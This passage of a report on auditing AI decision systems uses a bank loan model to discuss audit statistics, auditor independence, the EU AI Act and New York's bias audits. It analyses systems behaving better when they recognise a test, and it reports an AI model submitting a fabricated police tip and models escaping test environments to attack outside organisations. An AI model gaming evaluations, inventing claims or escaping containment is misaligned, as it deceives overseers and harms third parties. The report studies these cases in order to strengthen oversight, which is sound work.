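A second method resets the allowance to 5 per cent at every audit, which deVadoss describes as the usual practice. Under the third, alpha-investing, the allowance carries over between audits. The bank stakes part of it on each audit, losing slightly more than the stake if the system fails and gaining up to 5 percentage points if it passes. The bank can therefore use lenient tests if its systems keep passing, but has less and less to stake if they keep failing.

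| Method | Acceptable systems certified | Sequences with a false certification | False share of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Resetting | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |

These results are for the borderline case, in which unacceptable systems failed 5 per cent of the time. deVadoss's formula for the last column adds 0.95 to the number of certificates, so the raw shares are slightly higher. When the unacceptable systems failed 8 per cent of the time, false certifications almost disappeared under all three methods, but halving still certified only 21 per cent of acceptable systems.

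Resetting did better than alpha-investing on all three measures here because most of the simulated systems were good. But deVadoss's verdict that resetting "gives nothing" is about guarantees. Under resetting, a bank whose system always failed exactly 5 per cent of the time would still pass at least one of 24 audits with a probability of about 58 per cent. Under alpha-investing, a bank that submitted only unacceptable systems would obtain at most 0.05 false certificates on average, however often it tried.

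The regulator must therefore decide which error to limit. If a single false certification could kill people, as with software that sets drug doses, halving is worth the expense of larger samples. For consumer loans, it seems reasonable to accept an occasional false certificate as long as nearly all certificates are sound, so alpha-investing fits better. Either way, the allowance should belong to the firm, because a bank could otherwise get a fresh one by registering the same system under a new name.

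### Triggers that are too sensitive

Suppose correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt voids the claim, and the system stays off until it passes a new audit. If the bank's three loan officers do all 400 hours of grading, they need just over four weeks. About 3,200 applications arrive in that time, and nobody is free to decide them.

deVadoss gives a simple condition for when withdrawal is worthwhile. If the system fails at rate $p_1$, the fallback fails at rate $p_f$, and using the fallback costs $f$ per case, withdrawal reduces the total loss only if

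$$f < p_1 - p_f$$

Here $f$ is measured as a fraction of the harm from one wrong decision. If the system fails 20 per cent of the time and the officers 1 per cent, withdrawal is worthwhile as long as the delay and extra work cause less than 19 per cent of that harm. If the trigger was a false alarm and the system still fails only 2.5 per cent of the time, the delay and extra work would have to cause less than 1.5 per cent of that harm, which is unlikely when people are waiting weeks for an answer.

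Sensitive triggers also discourage useful changes. A bank that expects a four-week shutdown may put off a patch that catches forged payslips. The AI Act's exemption for older systems has a similar effect, because the bank can lose it by improving the design. Brundage and colleagues therefore warn auditors against overreacting to changes.

Many changes, each small enough to escape review, can together produce a very different system. *R-BED* doesn't cover this build-up in its rules, but it advises organisations to set a cumulative limit. The FDA has a useful precedent for devices that reach the market by comparison with an existing one. The manufacturer must use the version of the existing device that was authorised before any changes under the plan, RAPS reported.

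The bank could do the same by rerunning its audited cases after each change and comparing the new decisions with the audited version's. Suppose the audit found 8 failures in 400 cases, and a corrected prompt changes two decisions. Even if both are now wrong, the total is 10, which is within the limit of 11, so officers don't have to regrade anything. If five decisions change, officers can regrade those five in about five hours.

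The people making the changes must not know which cases are in the sample, or they could tune the system to pass. Each rerun uses up some of the error allowance, and rerunning old cases doesn't test how the system handles new kinds of applicants. Within those limits, the bank could fix a spelling mistake in an afternoon and keep its system running.

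## Choosing auditors and keeping the audit honest

Suppose the loan officers find 13 failures among the 400 sampled cases, and two of them are borderline. The bank passes if it has no more than 11 failures, so whoever settles those two cases decides whether it passes. The result therefore depends partly on who employs the auditor, who pays her and who checks her work.

### Four kinds of auditor

Internal auditors know the bank's software and staff, and they can start work on the day somebody changes the prompt, but they are judging their own employer's product. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) considers internal audit insufficient for public assurance. It compares relying on internal audit to a business refusing an outside audit of its accounts because it has already checked them itself. The paper also warns that a company can find failures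 through in-house tests, patch them and test again without outsiders ever learning of them. It says auditors should report a failure even if the company has since corrected it.

An outside firm that the bank chooses and pays has seen other companies' systems, but it also wants the bank to hire it again. Brundage and colleagues say the fee should never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough if the auditor expects to lose the next contract after a bad report. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company, separate auditing from consulting, and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. That limit is hard to meet in frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems) because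 there are few clients.

A third party could instead assign the auditor, pay her, or both. The money might come from insurers, a fund run by the regulator, or a levy on the industry. If an audit takes 400 hours at €50 an hour, two audits a year cost €40,000, which is €1 for each of the bank's 40,000 applications. Insurers have a financial interest in accurate audits, but only for the harms they pay for. An insurer that covers bad loans would care much more about wrongful approvals than wrongful refusals. Brundage and colleagues favour moving away from payment by the audited company, but don't recommend a particular alternative because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

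Government inspectors don't depend on fees from the companies they inspect, and a law can give them the power to demand records. They may, however, face political pressure, and governments struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay. A government can build a skilled team, but doing so is expensive. The UK AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and has annual funding of £66 million.

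The table gives rough judgements, not measurements:

| Auditor | Independence from the company | Knowledge | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Low | Knows this system best | Staff salaries | Hours or days |
| Chosen and paid by the company | Limited by the hope of repeat work | Broad, but depends on access | Audit fee | Weeks or months |
| Assigned or paid through a third party | Higher, if the third party is neutral | Broad, but a new auditor has to learn the system | Fee plus administration | Somewhat slower |
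| Government | High | Varies with pay and recruitment | Public money | Often slowest |

For the loan system, it would make sense to leave daily monitoring to internal staff and have the regulator assign an outside firm to each 400-case audit. Government inspectors could then repeat a few of those audits.

### AI Assurance Levels

Even an independent auditor may have to take much of what a company tells her on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much. They designed the levels for companies that build frontier AI, and the demands on auditors' independence increase with each level:

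| Level | Duration | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss | Independence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety documents | Anything the company deliberately hides | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Carelessness; favourable selection of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Waiting periods; income from several clients |
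| 3: high | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Payment by someone other than the company |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2, in the near term, for the most advanced companies.

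In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, but thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. The main difficulty is showing that the documents auditors receive leave nothing out. A company could disable a safety feature in moments, or an employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and neither would necessarily appear in those documents. Auditors would need, among other things, a reliable account of what the company's computers had been doing.

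Since then, the main progress has been in demand for auditors. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) explains that, from 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must have an outside auditor check their compliance every year. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of that revenue threshold.

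In September, six companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in early December to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, had already objected that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a company's safety controls and then audit them. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter qualifications, but she is right that the accord leaves these questions open.

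Hiring an auditor doesn't supply the technical tools that levels 3 and 4 lacked in January. Krywko's 2026 article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### Who audits the auditors

Auditors who approve a bad system may lose their reputation. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out. But by then investors had lost their money. The US Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of publicly traded companies.

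Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that would set standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Its staff would work for a non-profit organisation, which could pay them more than a government could, but a government would have to approve the body's standards. An overseer could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. If the first auditor found 8 failures among the bank's 400 cases and the second found 19, the overseer would have to find out why.

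Manheim and colleagues argue for a standing board because fixed standards go out of date. ChatGPT's underlying model and the ways people could use it changed greatly within a year, so a standard written for the first version would soon have missed much of what mattered. Their example from accounting is the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the rules for American companies' accounts and gives guidance when new questions arise. Unlike the PCAOB, it doesn't inspect auditors. Manheim and colleagues leave open whether an AI board should accredit auditors or only publish standards. For the loan system, I would put inspection first, because the bank's claim already sets the pass mark and the most likely weakness is how people judge the cases.

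The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to handle both accreditation and funding, because companies now choose their own outside assessors. California has started with a law on registering AI auditors, which was completed on 9 September according to CalMatters' legislative record *AB 1405* (2026). The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for the California bills, says the law prohibits unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia is studying a licensing scheme.

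All these plans face a shortage of qualified people. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would audit, so strict conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool further. An overseer would also need to recruit from the same pool. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers and letting recent company employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor. The shortage should matter less for the loan system, because checking its decisions mainly takes loan officers and a statistician.

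Another objection is that industry may capture the overseer, so that it protects the companies it should hold to account. Manheim and colleagues want AI companies to help set up the board, but they admit that a board wouldn't by itself solve the problem of capture. Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside both the AI and auditing industries significant representation on the board, draw its funding from several sources, and let several governments appoint members. These precautions would make capture harder but could slow decisions.

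Audits can also turn into box-ticking. Detailed rules encourage auditors to confirm that a document exists without checking whether anyone follows it, while vague rules let companies shop for a lenient auditor. Manheim and colleagues describe a further problem with numerical limits. If improving the system costs money, a bank with a 5 per cent limit has little reason to go much below it. They prefer standards built mainly on principles, with detailed rules that the board can revise. Such standards give auditors more discretion, which makes it more important to inspect their work.

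### When the bank declares an easier mix

Even an honest auditor can get a misleading result if the bank chooses what she tests. Suppose a new version of the loan system gets 2 per cent of salaried applications wrong and 12 per cent of self-employed ones, and 40 per cent of applicants are now self-employed. The true failure rate is

$$0.6 \times 2\% + 0.4 \times 12\% = 6\%$$

The bank declares that only 5 per cent are self-employed, and the auditor assembles her 400 test cases accordingly. In that sample the expected failure rate is

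$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 12\% = 2.5\%$$

The system's chance of passing rises from about 0.2 to 70 per cent, although nobody has changed the software or falsified a single case.

deVadoss proposes to compare the declaration with the applications that actually arrive and to charge the bank for the difference. Leaving out a part that doesn't depend on the declaration, the expected penalty is

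$$\lambda \sum_c (\hat{q}_c - q_c)^2$$

Here $\hat{q}_c$ is the declared share of cases of kind $c$, $q_c$ is the real share, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The bank's declaration is wrong by 35 percentage points for each group, so the sum is $0.35^2 + 0.35^2 = 0.245$. If passing is worth €1 million to the bank and $\lambda$ is €10 million, this lie costs the bank €2.45 million in penalties and brings in about €700,000 on average.

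Under any finite penalty, some lie is usually small enough to be worth telling, because halving a small lie reduces the penalty to a quarter but the gain only to about half. The regulator therefore can't guarantee complete honesty, but it can limit how much a false declaration hides.

deVadoss simulated 500 deployments, in 421 of which the system's true failure rate was above 5 per cent. With no penalty, operators who declared whatever served them best got those systems through with an average probability of 0.457. With $\lambda$ at ten times the value of passing, the probability fell to 0.002, about the same as if everyone had told the truth.

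The penalty works only if the regulator can see the real traffic. The penalty also treats an honest but wrong forecast like a lie. If layoffs doubled the share of self-employed applicants after the bank filed its declaration, the bank would have to pay, so it should be able to correct the declaration as soon as the mix changes. Once the new version is in use, the auditor can avoid most of the problem by drawing her sample from real applications.

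### When the system recognises a test

A system may also behave better when it recognises a test. Test cases can differ from ordinary ones in small ways, such as having unusually tidy documents. deVadoss cites research showing that language models can act differently when they infer that they are being evaluated. People do this too, and a reviewer who knows that the auditor will see a case may spend ten minutes on it instead of forty seconds.

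deVadoss calculated the effect for a system that fails 6 per cent of the time, assuming that it fails 60 per cent less often on the test cases it recognises. The audit uses the usual 400 cases and pass mark of 11:

| Share of test cases recognised | Failure rate in the audit | Probability of wrongly passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 0.002 |
| Half | 4.2% | 0.087 |
| Three quarters | 3.3% | 0.330 |
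| All | 2.4% | 0.743 |

A larger sample wouldn't help with the last row, because it would only measure the misleading 2.4 per cent more precisely.

The remedy is to select real cases secretly and reveal the selection later. Suppose the claim covers 20,000 applications. Before the first one arrives, the auditor picks 400 serial numbers at random. She combines the list with a long random number and publishes a hash of the two. Nobody can work out the list from the hash, and she can't swap in another list later because its hash would be different.

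The system then handles all 20,000 applications without any sign of which ones will count. At the end, the auditor publishes the list and the random number so that anyone can check them against the hash. The hash chain on the bank's records stops the bank from altering the chosen cases once it sees the list. With sealed sampling, the 6 per cent system wrongly passes with probability 0.002, however good it is at recognising tests.

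The auditor could also hide the sample from the system by drawing it after the decisions. Sealing it beforehand also keeps her from picking easy cases after seeing the results, which is useful if the bank pays her. For weekly monitoring, she can seal a separate list for each week and open it when the week ends.

An overseer can also use the same sample to check auditors. If an auditor certified the system based on a 2.4 per cent failure rate but 6 per cent of the sealed cases failed, the overseer could mark down her record. deVadoss suggests a squared-error score, under which auditors do best on average by reporting the true rate.

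Like deVadoss's other results, these don't come from a working AI system, and the 60 per cent improvement on recognised tests is an assumption. Sealed sampling also requires that people can judge the cases afterwards and that the system can't detect the judging while deciding. It measures only real use, so companies still need staged tests before release to catch serious failures that could harm the first people affected.

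The most important assumption is that the judges are independent. If they overlook 60 per cent of the failures, a bad system benefits as much as it would from recognising every test, so a biased panel can undo all the benefit of secret selection. The bank's own loan officers shouldn't make the final decision on these cases, because they would be judging their employer. The auditor could hire experienced officers from elsewhere, pay them the same whatever they find, and have the overseer give some of their cases to a second panel.

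## Acting on findings

Suppose the supplier of the loan system's language model changes it without telling the bank, and the new version misreads some tax returns. The ten documents that the bank tests every day include no such returns. The system now gets 22 per cent of self-employed applications wrong and still gets 2 per cent of salaried ones wrong, or 8 per cent overall. The bank's separate score for self-employed applicants reaches the alarm level after about six weeks. By then the system has decided about 1,400 of their applications, about 300 of them wrongly. Another 150 applications of all kinds arrive every working day.

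### From alarm to restart

The bank should settle in advance who decides what after an alarm, because the person who runs the lending business has a strong reason to wait. Apart from the 15-day limit, which comes from the AI Act, the deadlines here are illustrative:

| Step | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the alarm | Outside auditor | Two working days |
| Limit the system | Head of consumer lending | Day of the alarm |
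| Switch to the fallback | Head of consumer lending | Day of confirmation |
| Inform those affected | Head of compliance | Applicants within two weeks; the supervisor within 15 days at most if it is a serious incident |
| Correct the fault | Head of the data team, with the supplier | Four weeks |
| Retest | Outside auditor | Before any restart |
| Restore or withdraw | Head of consumer lending after a pass; otherwise the board | Eight weeks |

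An alarm can be false, or come from a changed AI grader or a broken log. To check it, officers from outside the bank regrade the cases that raised the score, plus 30 recent applications from each group. If they find seven failures among the self-employed and none among the salaried, the fault is real and the bank knows roughly where to look. If the auditor misses her deadline, the alarm should count as confirmed, so that nobody gains by delaying her.

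The first limit should take effect on the day of the alarm, without waiting for confirmation. The system holds every refusal of a self-employed applicant until a person has reviewed it. A wrongly refused applicant may go to a more expensive lender within days, whereas a two-day wait does her little harm.

The people to inform include applicants the system has already refused. If it turned down 40 per cent of the 1,400, the bank has about 560 files to reopen, or three weeks' work for its three loan officers. Once the data team has a corrected model, the team can use it to reread the old tax returns and list those where the income figure changes, so that officers start with those files. The letter to these applicants should say that the earlier decision may have been wrong and offer a new one made by a person.

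The corrected system is a new configuration, so the old conformance claim still doesn't hold and the auditor has to run the test again. The fallback reduces the work, because while officers decide self-employed applications by hand, the corrected system can process the same applications without affecting anyone. After four weeks, about 770 cases will already have one officer's decision, and an officer from outside the bank can provide a second decision for those in the sample. The auditor still has to draw salaried cases separately, because a repair for one group can cause errors for the other.

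If the system fails the retest, the board has to decide whether to withdraw it permanently, at least for self-employed applicants. About 230 of them apply each week, and one additional loan officer could handle them all.

### How much to switch off

Withdrawing a faulty system reduces failures but does not necessarily leave people better off. A bank that stopped deciding applications would have no failures to report. deVadoss shows that any measure that counts only failures favours withdrawal, however expensive the fallback.

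In his simulation of a monitored system, the failure rate rose from 2 per cent to either 20 or 8 per cent, and a fallback that failed 1 per cent of the time took over after an alarm. In the runs with the large jump, average failures per 2,000 cases fell from 219.9 to 40.6. In the runs with the small rise they fell from 100.2 to 84.1, a modest gain because the monitor often missed the change or noticed it late. Total loss, which adds the cost of running the fallback, gave a different picture. It is measured here in units of the harm from one wrong decision:

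| Failure rate after the change | Fallback cost per case | Loss if the system keeps running | Loss if it stops at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.15 | 219.9 | 182.2 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 219.9 | 229.4 |
| 8% | 0.06 | 100.2 | 97.9 |
| 8% | 0.08 | 100.2 | 102.5 |

The break-even fallback cost is the difference between the two failure rates, as deVadoss's rule for withdrawal predicts. It is 0.19 after the large jump and 0.07 after the small one. A regulator who saw only the failure counts would record an improvement in all four rows. deVadoss therefore wants incident records to include how many cases went to the fallback and what that cost.

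The simulation gives every case the same fallback cost, which is unrealistic when the fallback is review by three people and cases have to queue. For the loan system, assume that a wrong decision does €1,000 of combined harm to the applicant and the bank, that half an hour of an officer's time costs €25, and that each week of waiting costs an applicant €20.

If all applications go to the officers, each one is 7 percentage points less likely to end in a wrong decision, which is worth €70. But the officers can handle only about 190 of the 770 applications that arrive each week. Someone who applies a week after the switch has 580 people ahead of her and waits three weeks. That wait and the officer's time together cost €85, which exceeds the €70 benefit, so in her case the switch does more harm than good.

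The calculation changes when the bank considers the two groups separately:

| Sent to the officers | Harm avoided per application | Fallback cost per application |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | (8% − 1%) × €1,000 = €70 | €85 after one week |
| Self-employed only | (22% − 1%) × €1,000 = €210 | About €41 after four weeks |
| Salaried only | (2% − 1%) × €1,000 = €10 | At least €25 |

The officers can nearly keep up if they handle only the self-employed applicants. The queue grows by about 40 a week, so even after four weeks the wait is less than a week. The bank should therefore send self-employed applicants to the officers and let the system keep deciding salaried applications, where it works as well as before. The overall failure rate would then be 1.7 per cent.

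The conclusion depends heavily on the €1,000 assigned to each wrong decision. At €100, handling even the self-employed applications by hand would cost more than it saved. A bank that counted only its own losses might well choose a figure that low, since it loses some interest from a wrongful refusal, while the applicant may lose her van. The regulator should therefore agree on the value with the bank before any alarm. The conformance claim should also allow a partial switch to manual handling like this one, since deVadoss's version withdraws the whole system.

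### Monitoring and reporting under the AI Act

Article 72 of the Act requires post-market monitoring throughout a high-risk system's lifetime, including checks that the system still complies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows what changed in July. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026, but it must now publish guidance with an optional template by 2 September 2027. The European Union's reason, given in the amending regulation, is that providers need room to fit monitoring to their own organisation. That is reasonable for a small company, but two banks with the same loan system may now measure different things, making them harder for a supervisor to compare. Banks may also build the plan into the governance systems that financial law already requires,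 provided the protection is equivalent.

Article 73 covers serious incidents. These are faults that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest date depends on the kind of incident, counting from the day when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it:

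- two days for critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement (roughly, one that harms people in several member states)
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for anything else

The first report may be incomplete. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. For a bank's own loan system, that authority is normally the national financial supervisor.

It is unclear whether 300 wrong loan decisions count as a serious incident. EU equality law does not protect self-employed people as such. If the system had misread maternity-pay statements instead, it would have refused mostly women, and the bank might have broken the rules against sex discrimination in services. A data-protection lawyer could also argue that recording the wrong income breaches the duty to keep personal data accurate, a duty that also protects a fundamental right. The definition sets no minimum number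 of victims, so much depends on the provider's judgment. Since an incomplete report is allowed, a provider in doubt can report early with little effort.

After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to investigate without delay, but it must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. The bank's data team should therefore save the faulty version before changing it. When the model runs on a supplier's computers, the bank can't do this itself, so its contract should require the supplier to keep old versions for a fixed period.

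### Which duties already apply

The July amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act for high-risk systems. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which kept its original date, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, they concern only high-risk systems, and the article that sets out which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part. Article 72 also requires providers to check compliance with requirements that do not apply yet. The most natural reading is that both duties begin in practice on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, though the amendment doesn't say so explicitly.

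Even then, the exemption for systems already in service also covers these duties, so only other laws and its own promises would require the bank to monitor the system and respond to an alarm. By contrast, the duties on companies that build general-purpose AI models already apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic ran an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form and said it might have information about a case (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip*, Associated Press).

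Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October, 83 days later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report. The model had claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page described nobody. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. A list of permitted actions would have been safer, because the writer of a list of prohibited actions has to foresee every mistake.

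The police said the tip had been marked as spam and that nobody had passed it on for investigation. The direct harm was therefore small, but Anthropic's own monitoring did not prevent it. If an investigator had taken the tip seriously, she could have spent weeks looking for a witness who did not exist, and nobody could have warned her. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic also had to switch off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

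This was a test. In a mature system in routine use, a delay of the same length can do more damage because the errors accumulate. The faulty loan system makes about 50 wrong decisions a week on self-employed applicants, so an alarm after 83 days (about 12 weeks) instead of six weeks would have raised the total from about 300 to about 600.

### What the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. In August the Commission used its new enforcement powers for the first time. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and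 copyright.

By mid-October the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the two sets of break-ins. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

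According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked in November how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. An incident report should contain the basic facts requested in the first two questions, but the Commission was still asking for them four months after the first disclosures. The question about monitoring may matter more in the long run, since every step after an alarm depends on somebody noticing the problem.

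In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test meant to stay inside a closed environment that accidentally reached real companies does not fit neatly into either category. Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission accepts that argument, developers will have to monitor their tests about as carefully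 as their products.

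## What existing audit duties have achieved

The AI Act's requirements for systems like the bank's loan system do not apply yet, but two other audit duties already do. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and large online platforms in the EU published their first compulsory audit reports at the end of 2024. Both duties have produced plenty of reports, but it is much harder to tell whether they have made hiring fairer or platforms safer.

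### New York's bias audits

Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses a covered tool to score or select candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is

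$$\frac{40\%}{50\%} = 0.8$$

American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 complies by publishing it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, as a job seeker would. They searched in October and November 2023 and spent up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

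Despite these low numbers, the other employers may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

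The researchers call the result "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or has decided its tool is exempt. A similar rule for lending would let the bank avoid an audit by writing in its policy that the loan officer's opinion counts slightly more than the system's score, even if the officer spent only forty seconds on each case.

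The study has limits. It took place within five months of the law's start, and the sample came from employers that hire Cornell graduates, mostly for professional jobs. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

Employers also had a reason to withhold bad results. A low published ratio can become evidence in a discrimination case, which may cost far more than the city's fines. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer had removed its report, which showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, before the students began searching.

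### What the published audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, assembled a larger collection of 44 reports, which contained 116 audits published by early November 2024. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study counted ratios rather than audits, which helps reconcile the two results. An audit with twenty ratios is included in the 53 per cent even if only one of them is low.

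Missing data make even the favourable ratios doubtful. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the example above, another 25 applicants had not stated their sex. If a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and $x$ people of unknown sex might all belong to it, then

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

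The women's selection rate could be anywhere from 32 per cent (40 of 125) to 52 per cent (65 of 125). The men's rate is 50 per cent, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They thought it unlikely that all the missing applicants belonged to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

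Pooling can hide a problem even when no data are missing. An employer may rely on an audit that combines data from several employers using the same tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's own sample calculation appears to merge all the data, whatever the job or employer. An invented example shows what this can do:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
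|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Office | 25 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both merged | 75 of 200 | 75 of 200 | 1.0 |

The merged audit looks perfect, although the tool strongly favours men for one job and women for the other.

Sixteen per cent of the audit reports relied on test data instead of real applicants, which the law allows when there are too few real cases. In some of these, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results could not show how the tool treats people.

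The reports also do not show whether employers corrected anything. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Where they had both years, they struggled to interpret changes in the ratios because the reports lacked version numbers or other signs of whether the tool had changed. Some employers and auditors had overwritten the earlier report by posting the new one at the same address. A configuration digest and a public archive would have solved many of these problems at little expense.

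### Enforcement by complaint

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

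The agency had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. Because the agency had taken these companies from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, the comparison shows how carefully the city read the audits it had but doesn't cover employers that published none.

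The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is not very reassuring, because the agency depended on complaints and its hotline lost most of them. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up another process for finding violations, or investigate all of the possible violations. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

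Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities.

Even weak enforcement changed some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had avoided the tools altogether because of the law. One company in the Cornell study used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether the recruiters who replaced the software were fairer to candidates, because employers do not have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

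### Audits of large online platforms

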